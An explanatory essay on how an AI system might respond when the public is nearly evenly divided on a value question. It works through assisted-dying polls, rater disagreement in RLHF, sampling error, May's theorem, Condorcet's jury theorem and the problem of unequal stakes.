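# What an AI should do when the population is evenly divided on a value question

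## What does it mean for a population to be evenly divided on a value question?

*Justice After Identity* (2026) broadly defines AI alignment as making an artificial system behave consistently with human intentions, preferences or values. This definition causes few problems when people want roughly the same thing, but they disagree on some moral and political questions, and on a few of those the two sides are almost the same size. A system that should follow the population's values then has no obvious way to act, because taking either side would go against about half of the people it serves.

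Assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a terminally ill patient to end their life, is a question of this kind. On September 11, 2026, the British House of Commons rejected a bill to legalise it in England and Wales by 286 votes to 270, as the Associated Press reported in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). The vote would have been a tie if eight of the members who opposed the bill had supported it. The government stayed neutral, and members voted by conscience. The year before, the Commons had passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes, but it stalled in the unelected House of Lords.

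### Value questions and factual questions

A value question is a question about what is good, right or fair that agreement on the facts would not settle. For example, two people could agree on all the facts about prognosis, pain and palliative care and still disagree about whether a patient who will die within six months should be free to end their life with a doctor's help. Whether doctors can tell which patients will die within six months is, by contrast, a factual question, which the record of past prognoses would largely answer.

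The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of a couple who remember their anniversary as falling in different months. They disagree in belief, since they cannot both be right. If they want to dine together but one wants music and the other wants quiet, they disagree in attitude. Neither is mistaken, and no restaurant will satisfy both. In a more serious example from the same entry, two medical researchers agree about which disease each of two treatments might cure, but there is money to develop only one treatment, and they disagree about which disease should come first.

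Actual disputes rarely involve only one kind of disagreement. Stevenson thought that moral problems almost always involve both, as when a union and a company disagree about whether wages should rise and also about how much the cost of living has gone up. The Commons debate also involved both. Zubir Ahmed, a member of parliament and cancer surgeon, objected that when he has to predict whether a patient has six months to live he is "as often wrong as I am right". This is a factual objection that better methods of prognosis could in principle remove. Richard Moth, the leader of Catholics in England and Wales, called the bill "wrong in principle", an objection that better prognosis would not address. The worry about coercion of vulnerable patients combines the two kinds of disagreement, since it depends partly on how often coercion would happen and partly on how much of it a society should risk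 for the sake of those who choose freely.

Facts also fail to settle these disputes because people disagree about which facts matter. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that take part in contested discussions. The error rate of prognoses is irrelevant to someone who thinks that helping a patient to die is always wrong, but it may be decisive for someone who supports the practice within strict limits. An Oxford University Press summary of Stevenson likewise says that attitudes determine which disputed beliefs are relevant.

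Moral realists, who hold that there are objective moral truths, reject Stevenson's picture. *Moral Disagreement* (Tersman 2021) explains that they treat a moral disagreement as a conflict of belief in which at least one side is wrong. The definition of a value question used here is compatible with their view. Even if there is a true answer about assisted dying, agreement on the non-moral facts need not reveal it, and a developer has no accepted way to determine it. Realists also argue that many moral disputes grow out of disagreement about non-moral facts. People who differ over the death penalty, for example, often differ about its effects. This matters in practice because some of what looks like an even split over values might shrink with better evidence. How much would remain under ideal conditions is essentially an empirical question, as Tersman notes, and the evidence so far is tentative.

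The distinction between factual and value questions matters for an AI system because it affects how the system should treat a headcount. If half of a population thinks that doctors can predict death within six months and half thinks they can't, a system asked about it should look at the records and ignore the poll. With a value question there is nothing comparable to look up. In *Position*, a paper on how language models might represent differing values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define a correct answer as one that can be conclusively verified or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer needs only inconclusive evidence in its favour or the agreement of significant swaths of the population. By these definitions, both answers to an evenly divided value question are reasonable but neither is correct.

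### What counts as near-even

A near-even split is one close enough to 50–50 that the majority is small, or that the way opinion was measured leaves it uncertain which side has the majority. There is no exact cut-off. The Commons vote, at 51.4 percent to 48.6, is clearly a near-even split among lawmakers, but it is poor evidence of what the British public thinks.

Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* found Americans "nearly evenly split" on doctor-assisted suicide in May 2026. The Miami Herald reported that 49 percent called it morally acceptable and 45 percent morally wrong. Neither side reached half, and sampling error, the chance difference between the people polled and the whole population, could account for a good part of the four-point gap.

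The result also depends on which answers a poll offers. The Pew Research Center put a similar question to 8,937 American adults in May 2025 but allowed a third reply, that the practice is not a moral issue. Leppert (2026), in *About 6 in 10 Americans don’t have moral objections to medical aid*, reports that 35 percent chose "morally wrong", 34 percent "morally acceptable" and 29 percent "not a moral issue". The country is about evenly divided if the last group is left out, but the split is 63 to 35 if that group is added to those who find the practice acceptable, as in the article's title. The two polls were taken a year apart and worded differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that there is no single split on assisted dying. Both polls also asked about morality, and a person can think a practice wrong and still want it to be legal, so neither poll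 directly measures opinion on the question that parliaments vote on.

Whether a population is evenly divided also depends on whose opinion counts. In the Pew survey, Republicans and people who lean Republican were close to evenly divided, with 48 percent calling the practice wrong and 51 percent not, while among Democrats the figures were 23 and 76. A system that serves one of these groups faces a different division from one that serves the whole country. Slovenian voters struck down an assisted dying law in November 2025. Reuters' *Majority of Slovenians voted against law on assisted dying* (2025) put the partial count at 53.43 percent against and 46.57 percent in favour, and Euronews' *Slovenia rejects assisted dying law for terminally ill patients in referendum* (2025) put turnout at nearly 41 percent. So roughly 22 percent of eligible voters said no, 19 percent said yes, and the rest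 did not vote. A year earlier, Slovenian voters had backed legalisation in a nonbinding referendum.

### Why the split leaves an AI without an instruction

The instruction "follow human values" is too vague for a machine to act on without much more detail. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) presents this as a dilemma. If "human values" means the specific preferences that everyone shares, the set is effectively empty, because people value conflicting things. If it means abstractions such as justice or welfare, everyone can agree on them, but they are too general to determine what a system should do. The Slovenian campaign illustrates the problem with abstractions. The activist who led the opposition to the law declared, "Compassion has won," while the prime minister, who had supported it, called the issue "a matter of dignity, human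 rights, and individual choice". Hardly anyone on either side is against compassion or dignity, and an instruction to promote both would not determine which way a system should answer.

A developer could be more specific about where the values should come from. *Justice After Identity* lists average opinion, expert judgment, democratic consensus, fundamental rights and the interests of the most vulnerable as candidates. The choice among them may matter little when nearly everyone agrees, but it largely determines the outcome when the population is evenly divided, as it might be on assisted dying. There is then no consensus to follow, and the average of "legalise it" and "ban it" is not an answer. Both camps claim to speak for the vulnerable, but one means patients in pain and the other means patients who might be pressured to die.

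Much of what developers teach a language model about good answers comes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. The language model then produces more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model can pick up a position on assisted dying from the choices of the people who did the marking, even if nobody writes that position down.

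*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most RLHF systems derive a single score for each answer from pairwise comparisons. If two opposed answers get about the same score, the raters may have split into two committed camps, or they may all have found the answers equally good, and the score doesn't show which. Sorensen and colleagues also object that RLHF fits the model to an assumed "average" human preference, and so treats variation between people as noise. The makers of training datasets sometimes filter out examples on which raters disagree, as Bao and colleagues note, so the reward model is never trained on the examples that show a question is divided.

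### One policy for very many people

Human officials also face divided publics, and nobody expects a hospital doctor or a local judge to resolve the division before acting. The difference is that many more decisions can depend on a single AI system's view. Suppose 1,000 officials, picked at random from an evenly divided population, each decide one case by their own conscience. About 500 cases will go each way. One AI system with a fixed view would decide all 1,000 the same way. If opinion then moves from 51–49 to 49–51, about 20 of the officials' decisions would change, whereas a system that follows the majority would reverse all 1,000.

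Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's language model Claude should behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The document also warns that a model that nudges people towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society compared with an individual doing the same.

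There is a case for uniformity. When 1,000 officials decide separately, two patients in the same condition may get different treatment because different people were on duty, and many would call that unfair. Legislatures also impose one rule on millions of people, sometimes by a few votes. But voters elect the legislature and can replace it, and the Commons reversed its position on assisted dying from one year to the next. A company that trains a model has no comparable mandate from the people affected by the model's answers.

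### Three cases

Three examples will help compare the possible responses. In the first, a user asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. In the second, a self-driving car can no longer avoid an accident and must put either its passenger or a pedestrian at risk. Half of the population would protect the passenger and half the pedestrian. In the third, a hospital system ranks patients for intensive-care beds during a shortage. Half of the population wants the next bed to go to the patient likely to gain the most years of life, and the other half wants it to go to the patient in the most immediate danger. The car and hospital examples are invented, and their even splits are assumed.

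These cases differ first in who bears the consequences. The chatbot's answer mostly affects the user who asked for it. The car's behaviour also affects the pedestrian, a third party who did not choose its setting. In the hospital, giving a bed to one patient means another does not get it. Anthropic draws a similar line for Claude, which should respect people's right to make choices within their own purview, even at some risk to themselves, but should also act like a contractor who builds what clients want without violating the safety codes that protect others. People can also disagree about where the line runs. Supporters of assisted dying tend to describe it as a private decision, while opponents reply that a law permitting it changes the position of patients who never asked for it.

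Another difference is whether the system can serve both halves at once. A chatbot answering questions about assisted dying can, and Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing it: presenting the whole range of reasonable views, answering from a perspective that someone specifies, or giving each answer as often as the population gives it. A parliament voting on assisted dying cannot, since the bill either passes or fails. So the task can determine whether this is possible, even when the subject is the same. The car falls between these cases because it can do only one thing in any one accident, but two owners could have cars that follow different rules. But two patients competing for the same bed cannot each have their own ranking.

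Finally, it matters whether the decision comes up once or many times. The passenger and the pedestrian face a single accident, but the manufacturer's rule governs every such accident in the fleet, and the hospital's rule applies whenever a bed comes free. When a decision recurs, some cases can be decided the way one half of the population prefers and some the way the other half does. Repetition also means that a bad rule keeps doing damage until someone changes it.

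The main responses to a near-even split fall into four groups. Under majority rule, the system does what more people support, however small the margin. With user settings, each person chooses the moral rule that their own machine follows, as in the proposal for an "ethical knob" in self-driving cars. The system can also decline to decide, either by abstaining (taking no side) or by deferring, for example to the user, the law or an elected body. Finally, it can decide by chance, for example through a weighted lottery in which each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of support.

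## How can one tell that the split is real?

All of these responses are for a population that really is almost evenly divided, but a total close to 50–50 is weak evidence of that. Small samples often put the wrong side ahead. Even a large, accurate poll can give the same total for very different populations, and an AI system should not treat them all alike.

### How many people one has to ask

Suppose that 51 percent of a population wants assisted dying to be legal and 49 percent does not. Three people picked at random will reflect the true majority if all three are supporters (0.51³, or about 13.3 percent) or exactly two are (3 × 0.51² × 0.49, or about 38.2 percent). The total probability is about 51.5 percent, hardly better than a coin toss.

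Developers often train AI systems on datasets labeled by small panels of raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, points out that a 2–1 vote may only mean that one rater misread the post.

Larger samples improve accuracy only slowly, because the typical random error in a measured share shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 1,000 people, that error is about 1.6 percentage points. The true majority in this example is only one point above half, so about a quarter of such polls would show the wrong side ahead.

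| People asked | Chance that the sample shows the true majority (ties broken by a coin) | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5% | too few to be useful |
| 100 | 58% | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 74% | ±3.1 points |
| 9,600 | 97.5% | ±1.0 point |

The last row comes from the usual formula for the sample size, 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², which gives 9,604. Even a poll of that many people may not rule out a tie. If true support is exactly 51 percent, about half of polls this size will show less than 51 percent, and their margins of error will include 50 percent. A pollster who wants an 80 percent chance of ruling out a tie needs roughly 19,600 people.

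These figures are for a simple random sample, which pollsters rarely get. For a Lifeway Research poll of 1,200 American adults on physician-assisted suicide, the formula gives a margin of 2.8 points, but Catholic News Agency reported a stated margin of 3.1. Margins like these don't include errors from the wording of the question or from who declines to answer.

When people rate AI output, the same person also usually rates many items, so one unusual rater affects the results for all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many raters per item a reliable statistical test needs. For DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, the best number rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each person rating many items.

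### Whose split it is

An accurate total does not show who holds which view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80 percent favour an option, and in the other 20 percent do, so the population is split 50–50. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second is badly wrong about both, but its predicted total is still correct.

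Wu and Bodhwani measure the error with total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The distance is 0 for the population and 0.6 for each group, so a developer who checked only the population would find no error.

The same example shows that the majority can change depending on who is counted in the population, even if nobody changes their mind. If the group with 80 percent support makes up 52 percent of the population, total support is 51.2 percent. If it makes up 48 percent, total support is 48.8 percent.

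Real polls show milder versions of this pattern. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples). Nationally, 49 percent wanted to keep them and 48 percent wanted equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But 73 percent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment.

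The American division over the morality of assisted dying is more mixed, with disagreement both between political groups and within them. In the Pew survey that Leppert describes, 55 percent of conservative Republicans called the practice morally wrong and 22 percent called it acceptable, while the figures for liberal Democrats were 12 and 55 percent. Moderate and liberal Republicans, at 34 and 35 percent, and conservative and moderate Democrats, at 32 and 34 percent, were almost as evenly divided as the country.

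In Li, Mire and colleagues' *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent of the variation in the ratings, or 7 percent when the analysis also included combinations of traits. The researchers had chosen requests that ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, so most of the variation was bound to come from the requests. Even so, a chatbot that guessed a user's view from these traits would often be wrong.

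Looking at smaller groups also brings back the sampling problem. A group that makes up a tenth of a 1,000-person poll contains about 100 people, and the margin of error for its result is nearly ten points.

### Four populations with the same total

A 50–50 result can come from two groups with firm views, from many people who are torn, from careless or unstable answers, or from people who understood the question differently. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that helps distinguish some of these cases. The formula is meant to measure how much people disagree about what a law or rule permits, but the algebra works for any yes-or-no question.

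Let *x* be the probability that a particular person says yes when asked, and let *m* be the average of *x* over everyone. Disagreement is 4*m*(1 − *m*), which is 0 if everyone always gives the same answer and 1 if the total is evenly split. It is the sum of two parts:

4*m*(1 − *m*) = average of 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 4 × variance of *x*

The average on the right measures indecision within each person, and the variance term measures differences between people. If half the population always says yes and half always says no, the indecision part is 0 and the difference part is 1. If every person is equally likely to say yes or no, the indecision part is 1 and the difference part is 0. If half the people say yes 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time, the indecision part is 0.64 and the difference part is 0.36. A poll would find an even split in all three populations.

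An ordinary poll asks each person once, so everyone has a recorded *x* of either 0 or 1, and all the disagreement looks like a difference between people even when individuals are themselves torn. Dong and colleagues instead ask each rater both whether a rule permits something and whether it prohibits it, and they count a person who says no to both as halfway between yes and no. A pollster could also repeat the question on another day.

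The formula still cannot distinguish people who are torn from people who answer carelessly, because both add to the indecision part. Nor can it distinguish people who firmly disagree from people who read the question differently, because both add to the difference part. Telling them apart takes other evidence.

Raters seem to split into firmly opposed camps less often than their overall rate of disagreement suggests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which people judged pairs of chatbot answers. After setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, it found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and on 24 percent in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. But raters had strong preferences on both sides in only 11 and 15 percent of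 all pairs, respectively.

Much of the disagreement also had little to do with morality. The researchers sorted samples of it by cause and found that answer length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases, while ambiguous requests played a part in about a fifth. These datasets consist mostly of everyday requests, so they are a poor guide to how often people hold firm views on assisted dying. But they do show that a developer can't assume raters who disagree have different values.

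If people in both camps hold their views firmly, asking more people will only measure the camps' sizes more exactly. A developer then has to choose among majority rule, user settings, having the AI decline to take a side, and picking a side at random.

### Careless and unstable answers

Random answers make a population look more evenly divided than it is. If 60 percent of people support a policy but half of the respondents answer at random, a poll will find about 55 percent support. Occasional slips have a similar but smaller effect. If each person gives the opposite of their usual answer one time in five, true support of 51 percent will appear as 50.6 percent, and the sample needed to make the margin of error as small as the gap between measured support and 50 percent rises from 9,600 to nearly 27,000.

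People who face the same hard moral choice again can realistically change their answer one time in five. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

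Some participants in the kidney study came to rely more on the factor they cared about most. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have become tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened. The hospital in the running example would face similar choices, and its developers would also have to ask people for their reasons to learn why their answers changed.

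Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish real preferences from answers by people who have no opinion, judgments made up on the spot, and mistakes in doing the task. In one dataset they found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to people having no opinion, including one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for a chatbot's reply to "Hello". They classified another 14 as judgments made on the spot, including ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Judgments made on the spot were the main type when the subject involved values.

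Removing unreliable raters can change which side has the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed the PluriHarms ratings. When they left out the raters who were most inconsistent on similar requests, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

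Filtering for consistency doesn't necessarily produce better verdicts. A person who rates nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent, and a filter that favours such people may remove one side of a real disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model. It is safer to repeat some questions, give less weight to answers that change for no apparent reason, and check whether this discounts more people on one side than on the other.

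### People who could accept either answer

A person who is torn between two options may find both acceptable, but this won't show if they can choose only one. Chua and colleagues tested this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 contested questions on topics such as religion, language and work. For each question, three participants marked each of three chatbot answers as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. In 70 percent of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer. For 79 percent of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants.

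Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the questions would have shown the same pattern, which is close to the 79 percent the study found. The study is therefore weak evidence that groups of people agree on several particular answers. It is better evidence that individuals often accept more than one answer, which asking only for their favourite would not have shown.

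This matters most for a system that needs one rule. If half the public prefers to give the next hospital bed to the patient who would gain the most years of life, but most of that half could accept giving it to the patient in the most danger, the hospital can choose the second rule without imposing something intolerable on half the population. The hospital should therefore ask people which rules they could accept as well as which one they prefer. A chatbot can help someone who is torn by setting out the considerations on each side, but this is less likely to help someone whose mind is made up.

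### Different readings of the question

In 1995, voters in Quebec rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point. Dong and colleagues cite this vote because the question's wording left real doubt about what a yes vote would have authorised. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough.

People also mean different things by "assisted dying." The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Exploring public views on assisted dying* (2024) reports a survey of 2,031 people in England. Before they saw a definition, 39 percent thought the term included withdrawing life support from a patient who can't survive without it. After they saw one, 71 percent supported letting health professionals prescribe lethal drugs to patients with a terminal illness, but only 38 percent supported it for patients with a mental illness. A single question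 about "assisted dying" could produce an even split among people who would largely agree about each kind of patient.

Wording can change a poll's result even when the subject stays nearly the same. In 2005, Gallup asked 516 Americans whether the law should allow doctors to end an incurable patient's life "by some painless means" if the patient and family requested it, and 75 percent said yes. It asked another 489 whether doctors should be allowed to "assist the patient to commit suicide" if the patient was in severe pain and requested it, and 58 percent said yes. Sampling error accounts for at most about six points of the 17-point difference. The questions differ in substance as well as tone, because the doctor ends the patient's life in the first and helps the patient do it in the second. Stated preferences about self-driving cars also shift with the wording.

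Americans are almost evenly split on whether doctor-assisted suicide is moral, but in 2024, 66 percent told Gallup that the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients in severe pain end their lives.

Raters of AI output can misread their task too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 DICES conversations, each rated by 123 people. For each rater, they trained a simple model to predict the person's verdicts from the content of the conversations, then compared the model's rules with rules learned from experts' verdicts. Some raters marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject without objecting to what the user had said, a case the instructions did not clearly cover.

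Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training where raters misunderstand the task, clearer rules where the rules are vague, and deliberation where people's values differ. They warn that vague rules and differing values are often hard to tell apart. If a developer spells out whether a chatbot may change the subject, raters will probably agree more, but the developer will also have decided the question against some of them. With assisted dying, a chatbot can avoid some of the confusion by asking which patients and which practice the user means.

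### When better information would dissolve the split

Some people's views depend on certain facts being true. King's College London's *Assisted dying* (2024) reports that 48 percent of supporters said they would probably change their position if someone chose an assisted death because they lacked access to other care. How often people would choose it for that reason is a factual question. People do not always predict their own reactions well, but few supporters would need to change sides to reverse a close split. If one in 25 did so, a 51–49 majority would become a 49–51 minority.

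The interviews about kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) support the same conclusion. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, some participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should matter. Others wanted more information before deciding and said it might change their initial judgment.

More information does not always resolve disagreements. Dong and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which raters judged whether one sentence followed from another. Many of their disagreements persisted when they had more context. Dong and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Chen and Zhang in which added context reduced people's uncertainty about a case, while discussion reduced their disagreements.

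If a split seems to depend on missing facts, a chatbot should supply them, such as what is known about access to palliative care, and say which are uncertain. A hospital can check its records to see how often the two rules for allocating beds would pick different patients. If they rarely would, people may still disagree about the principle, but the choice of rule will affect few patients. The hospital can also show people these results and survey them again, though it will need a provisional rule in the meantime.

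## Does a bare majority settle the matter?

Suppose the hospital surveys the public carefully and finds that 51 percent want the next intensive-care bed to go to the patient who would gain the most years of life, while 49 percent want it to go to the patient in the most immediate danger. The simplest response is to follow the majority, which is how legislatures usually decide. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many AI developers do the same, reducing raters' conflicting judgments to the majority's choice before training a reward model.

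### Why equal treatment leads to majority rule

When there are only two options, majority rule has a well-known mathematical defence. The American mathematician Kenneth May considered all the rules that turn a set of votes into a result, which can be a win for either option or a tie. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), he proved that majority rule is the only one that gives a result for every possible set of votes and also meets three conditions:

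- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote. If two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the two options alike. If everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or winning and someone moves towards it, that option wins.

Hansen (2009) sets out the proof in *Kenneth O. May*. An example with 100 voters and no abstentions illustrates it. By anonymity, only the totals matter. Suppose the vote is 50–50 and then everyone switches sides. The totals are still 50–50, so the result must stay the same, but neutrality requires it to reverse. Only a tie stays the same when reversed, so a 50–50 vote must produce a tie. If one person moves to option A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner at 51–49, and A keeps winning as more people join it. By neutrality, option B wins whenever B has more votes.

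The theorem means that anyone who wants a different rule for turning votes into a result has to give up at least one of the three conditions, but it doesn't show that those conditions are the right ones. Hansen gives examples of rules that break only one condition each. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity, requiring two-thirds support for one of the options breaks neutrality, and requiring unanimity for either option breaks positive responsiveness.

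The argument also depends on there being exactly two options. Suppose the hospital adds a third rule, first come, first served. A third of the public ranks the rules as years gained, then danger, then first come. Another third ranks them as danger, first come, years gained, and the last third as first come, years gained, danger. Two-thirds of the public then prefer years gained to danger, two-thirds prefer danger to first come, and two-thirds prefer first come to years gained. Every rule loses to another one, so whoever decides which two to put to the public has a lot of power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this paradox to the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794).

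### Exact ties

May's theorem allows ties, but a car that is about to hit someone has to do one thing or the other. Suppose its programmers make it protect the passenger if the public is split exactly 50–50. If everyone switched sides, the split would still be 50–50 and the car would still protect the passenger, although neutrality requires it to protect the pedestrian. Programming it to protect the pedestrian leads to the same problem. The programmers could avoid this by letting one particular person's vote decide, but that would violate anonymity.

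When an exact tie is possible, no rule that always picks one option without using chance can be both anonymous and neutral. A tiebreak has to favour a person, favour an option or use chance.

Exact ties are rare in large groups. If 1,000 people each vote as if by tossing a coin, they will tie about 2.5 percent of the time, and a million people will tie less than 0.1 percent of the time. But four people will tie 37.5 percent of the time, so a developer who uses panels of four raters needs a tiebreak fairly often when opinion is evenly divided.

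### The case for following 51 percent

In *Five to Four*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) asks what could justify deciding by a bare majority, and in particular why the US Supreme Court settles major questions by five votes to four. He rejects efficiency as a sufficient answer, because tossing a coin would be even quicker. Majority decisions do have the practical advantage that they tend to last longer than coin tosses. A second toss could immediately reverse the first, whereas the same majority will probably still be there if the group votes again.

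Waldron thinks the best argument for majority decision in a democracy is fairness. Majority decision gives each person's vote as much weight as possible without giving anyone's vote more weight than anyone else's. If 49 people could override 51, the votes of the 49 would count for more. This argument doesn't require the majority to be wise or its preferences to be good. It gives the losers a reason to accept a decision they still think is wrong, because the procedure treated them as equals.

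Another argument is that majority rule gives people the best chance of getting what they want. The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed this result, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Critique and comment*. If each person is equally likely to prefer either option, and gains 1 if the decision matches their preference and 0 if it doesn't, majority rule maximises each person's expected gain.

In a group of three under majority rule, a person is on the winning side unless both of the others disagree with them, so their chance of winning is 75 percent. If one person always decides, that person always wins and the others win half the time, for an average of about 67 percent. The average is 62.5 percent if a change requires all three to agree, and 50 percent if a coin toss decides.

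This advantage shrinks as the group grows. With 101 people who are each equally likely to prefer either option, majority rule gives a person a 54 percent chance of winning, and with 1,001 people the chance is 51.3 percent. A lottery would do only slightly worse on average. But in a country with 50 million adults, a 51–49 split still means a million more people are on one side than the other, and a defender of majority rule can reasonably ask why the larger group should lose.

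The Rae–Taylor result is most persuasive to someone who doesn't yet know which side they will be on. A person who knows they are in the 49 percent has no chance of winning this vote. They might still accept majority rule as a general policy, but only if they expect to win often enough on other questions.

### Whether the majority is more likely to be right

Condorcet also defended majority rule as a way to find correct answers rather than to satisfy preferences. His jury theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer, that each person has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, and that people vote independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single person, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. Waldron calculates that if three jurors are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority of them will be right 64.8 percent of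 the time.

People who are only slightly better than chance add much less. If each person is right 51 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 1,000 is right only about 74 percent of the time, by the same arithmetic as for polls. Adding people may not help at all if the new members are worse judges than the old ones. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a result by Paroush in which everyone is better than chance but each new member is closer to 50 percent than the last. If accuracy falls quickly enough from one member to the next, a huge group does no better than a coin toss.

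A more basic problem is that a value question may not have a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) says these theorems apply only to "correctness-apt" decisions, meaning those that can be correct or incorrect. The question of which hospital rule would save more years of life has a correct answer, but the question of whether years of life matter more than immediate danger may not. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the wording can matter. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union asks about their wishes, but the 2016 referendum asked whether the country "should" stay, and philosophers disagree about whether that question has a true answer. Even a moral realist who thinks the question about years of life has a true answer would need some reason to believe that most people are better than chance at finding it.

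The theorem's general figures also overstate the evidence from a close vote. Suppose that nine judges are each right 60 percent of the time, independently, and that both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand. A majority of the nine will be right about 73 percent of the time overall. But once the vote is known, the odds that the majority is right are (0.6/0.4) raised to the power of its lead. A 7–2 majority leads by five votes and has an 88 percent chance of being right. A 5–4 majority leads by one vote and has a 60 percent chance, the same as a single judge.

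Waldron reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. He argues that when nearly all experts agree, it is reasonable to dismiss one or two dissenters as mistaken, but when five experts disagree with four, we can infer very little from their expertise about who is right. He also doubts that Condorcet's theorem could reconcile the losers to a decision on something like abortion. They will think that the judges on the other side are worse than chance on this subject, and if most judges really are worse than chance, the theorem implies that the majority is more likely to be wrong.

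In a very large population, the same formula seems to favour the majority strongly. If a million people split 51–49, the majority leads by 20,000 votes and would almost certainly be right, even if each person were right only 51 percent of the time. This holds only if they judge independently, and people who read the same news or belong to the same party don't.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. If each voter's own accuracy is *p*, the majority of a huge group is almost certain to be right only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For voters who are right 51 percent of the time, this limit is about 2 percent. Above it, the majority will almost certainly be wrong whenever the leader is wrong. A chatbot that millions of people consult could become such a leader. If its developer then trained it to follow the majority,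 it would partly be following opinions copied from its own answers.

### How much each side cares

Majority rule depends only on how many people are on each side, not on how much they have at stake. Suppose 51 people would gain 1 unit each from a policy and 49 people would lose 2 units each. The policy would pass under majority rule, even though it would leave the group 47 units worse off, with a total gain of 51 and a total loss of 98.

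This objection is especially strong when the split is nearly even. With an 80–20 split, the majority's choice causes a net loss only if each member of the minority loses more than four times what each member of the majority gains. With a 51–49 split, a loss about 4 percent larger than the gain is enough.

The Rae–Taylor result avoids the problem by assuming that everyone has an equal stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, weighting each person's vote in proportion to their stake maximizes total welfare. With votes weighted this way, the minority in the example would win by 98 to 51.

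It is hard to find out what the stakes are. If a developer asks people how much they care and gives more weight to those who care more, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Some economists, including Kenneth Arrow, have also denied that one person's gain can be compared meaningfully with another's loss. People may also disagree about what should count as a stake. A terminally ill patient who wants help to die clearly has one, but it is less clear how much weight to give the distress of a stranger who thinks the practice is wrong.

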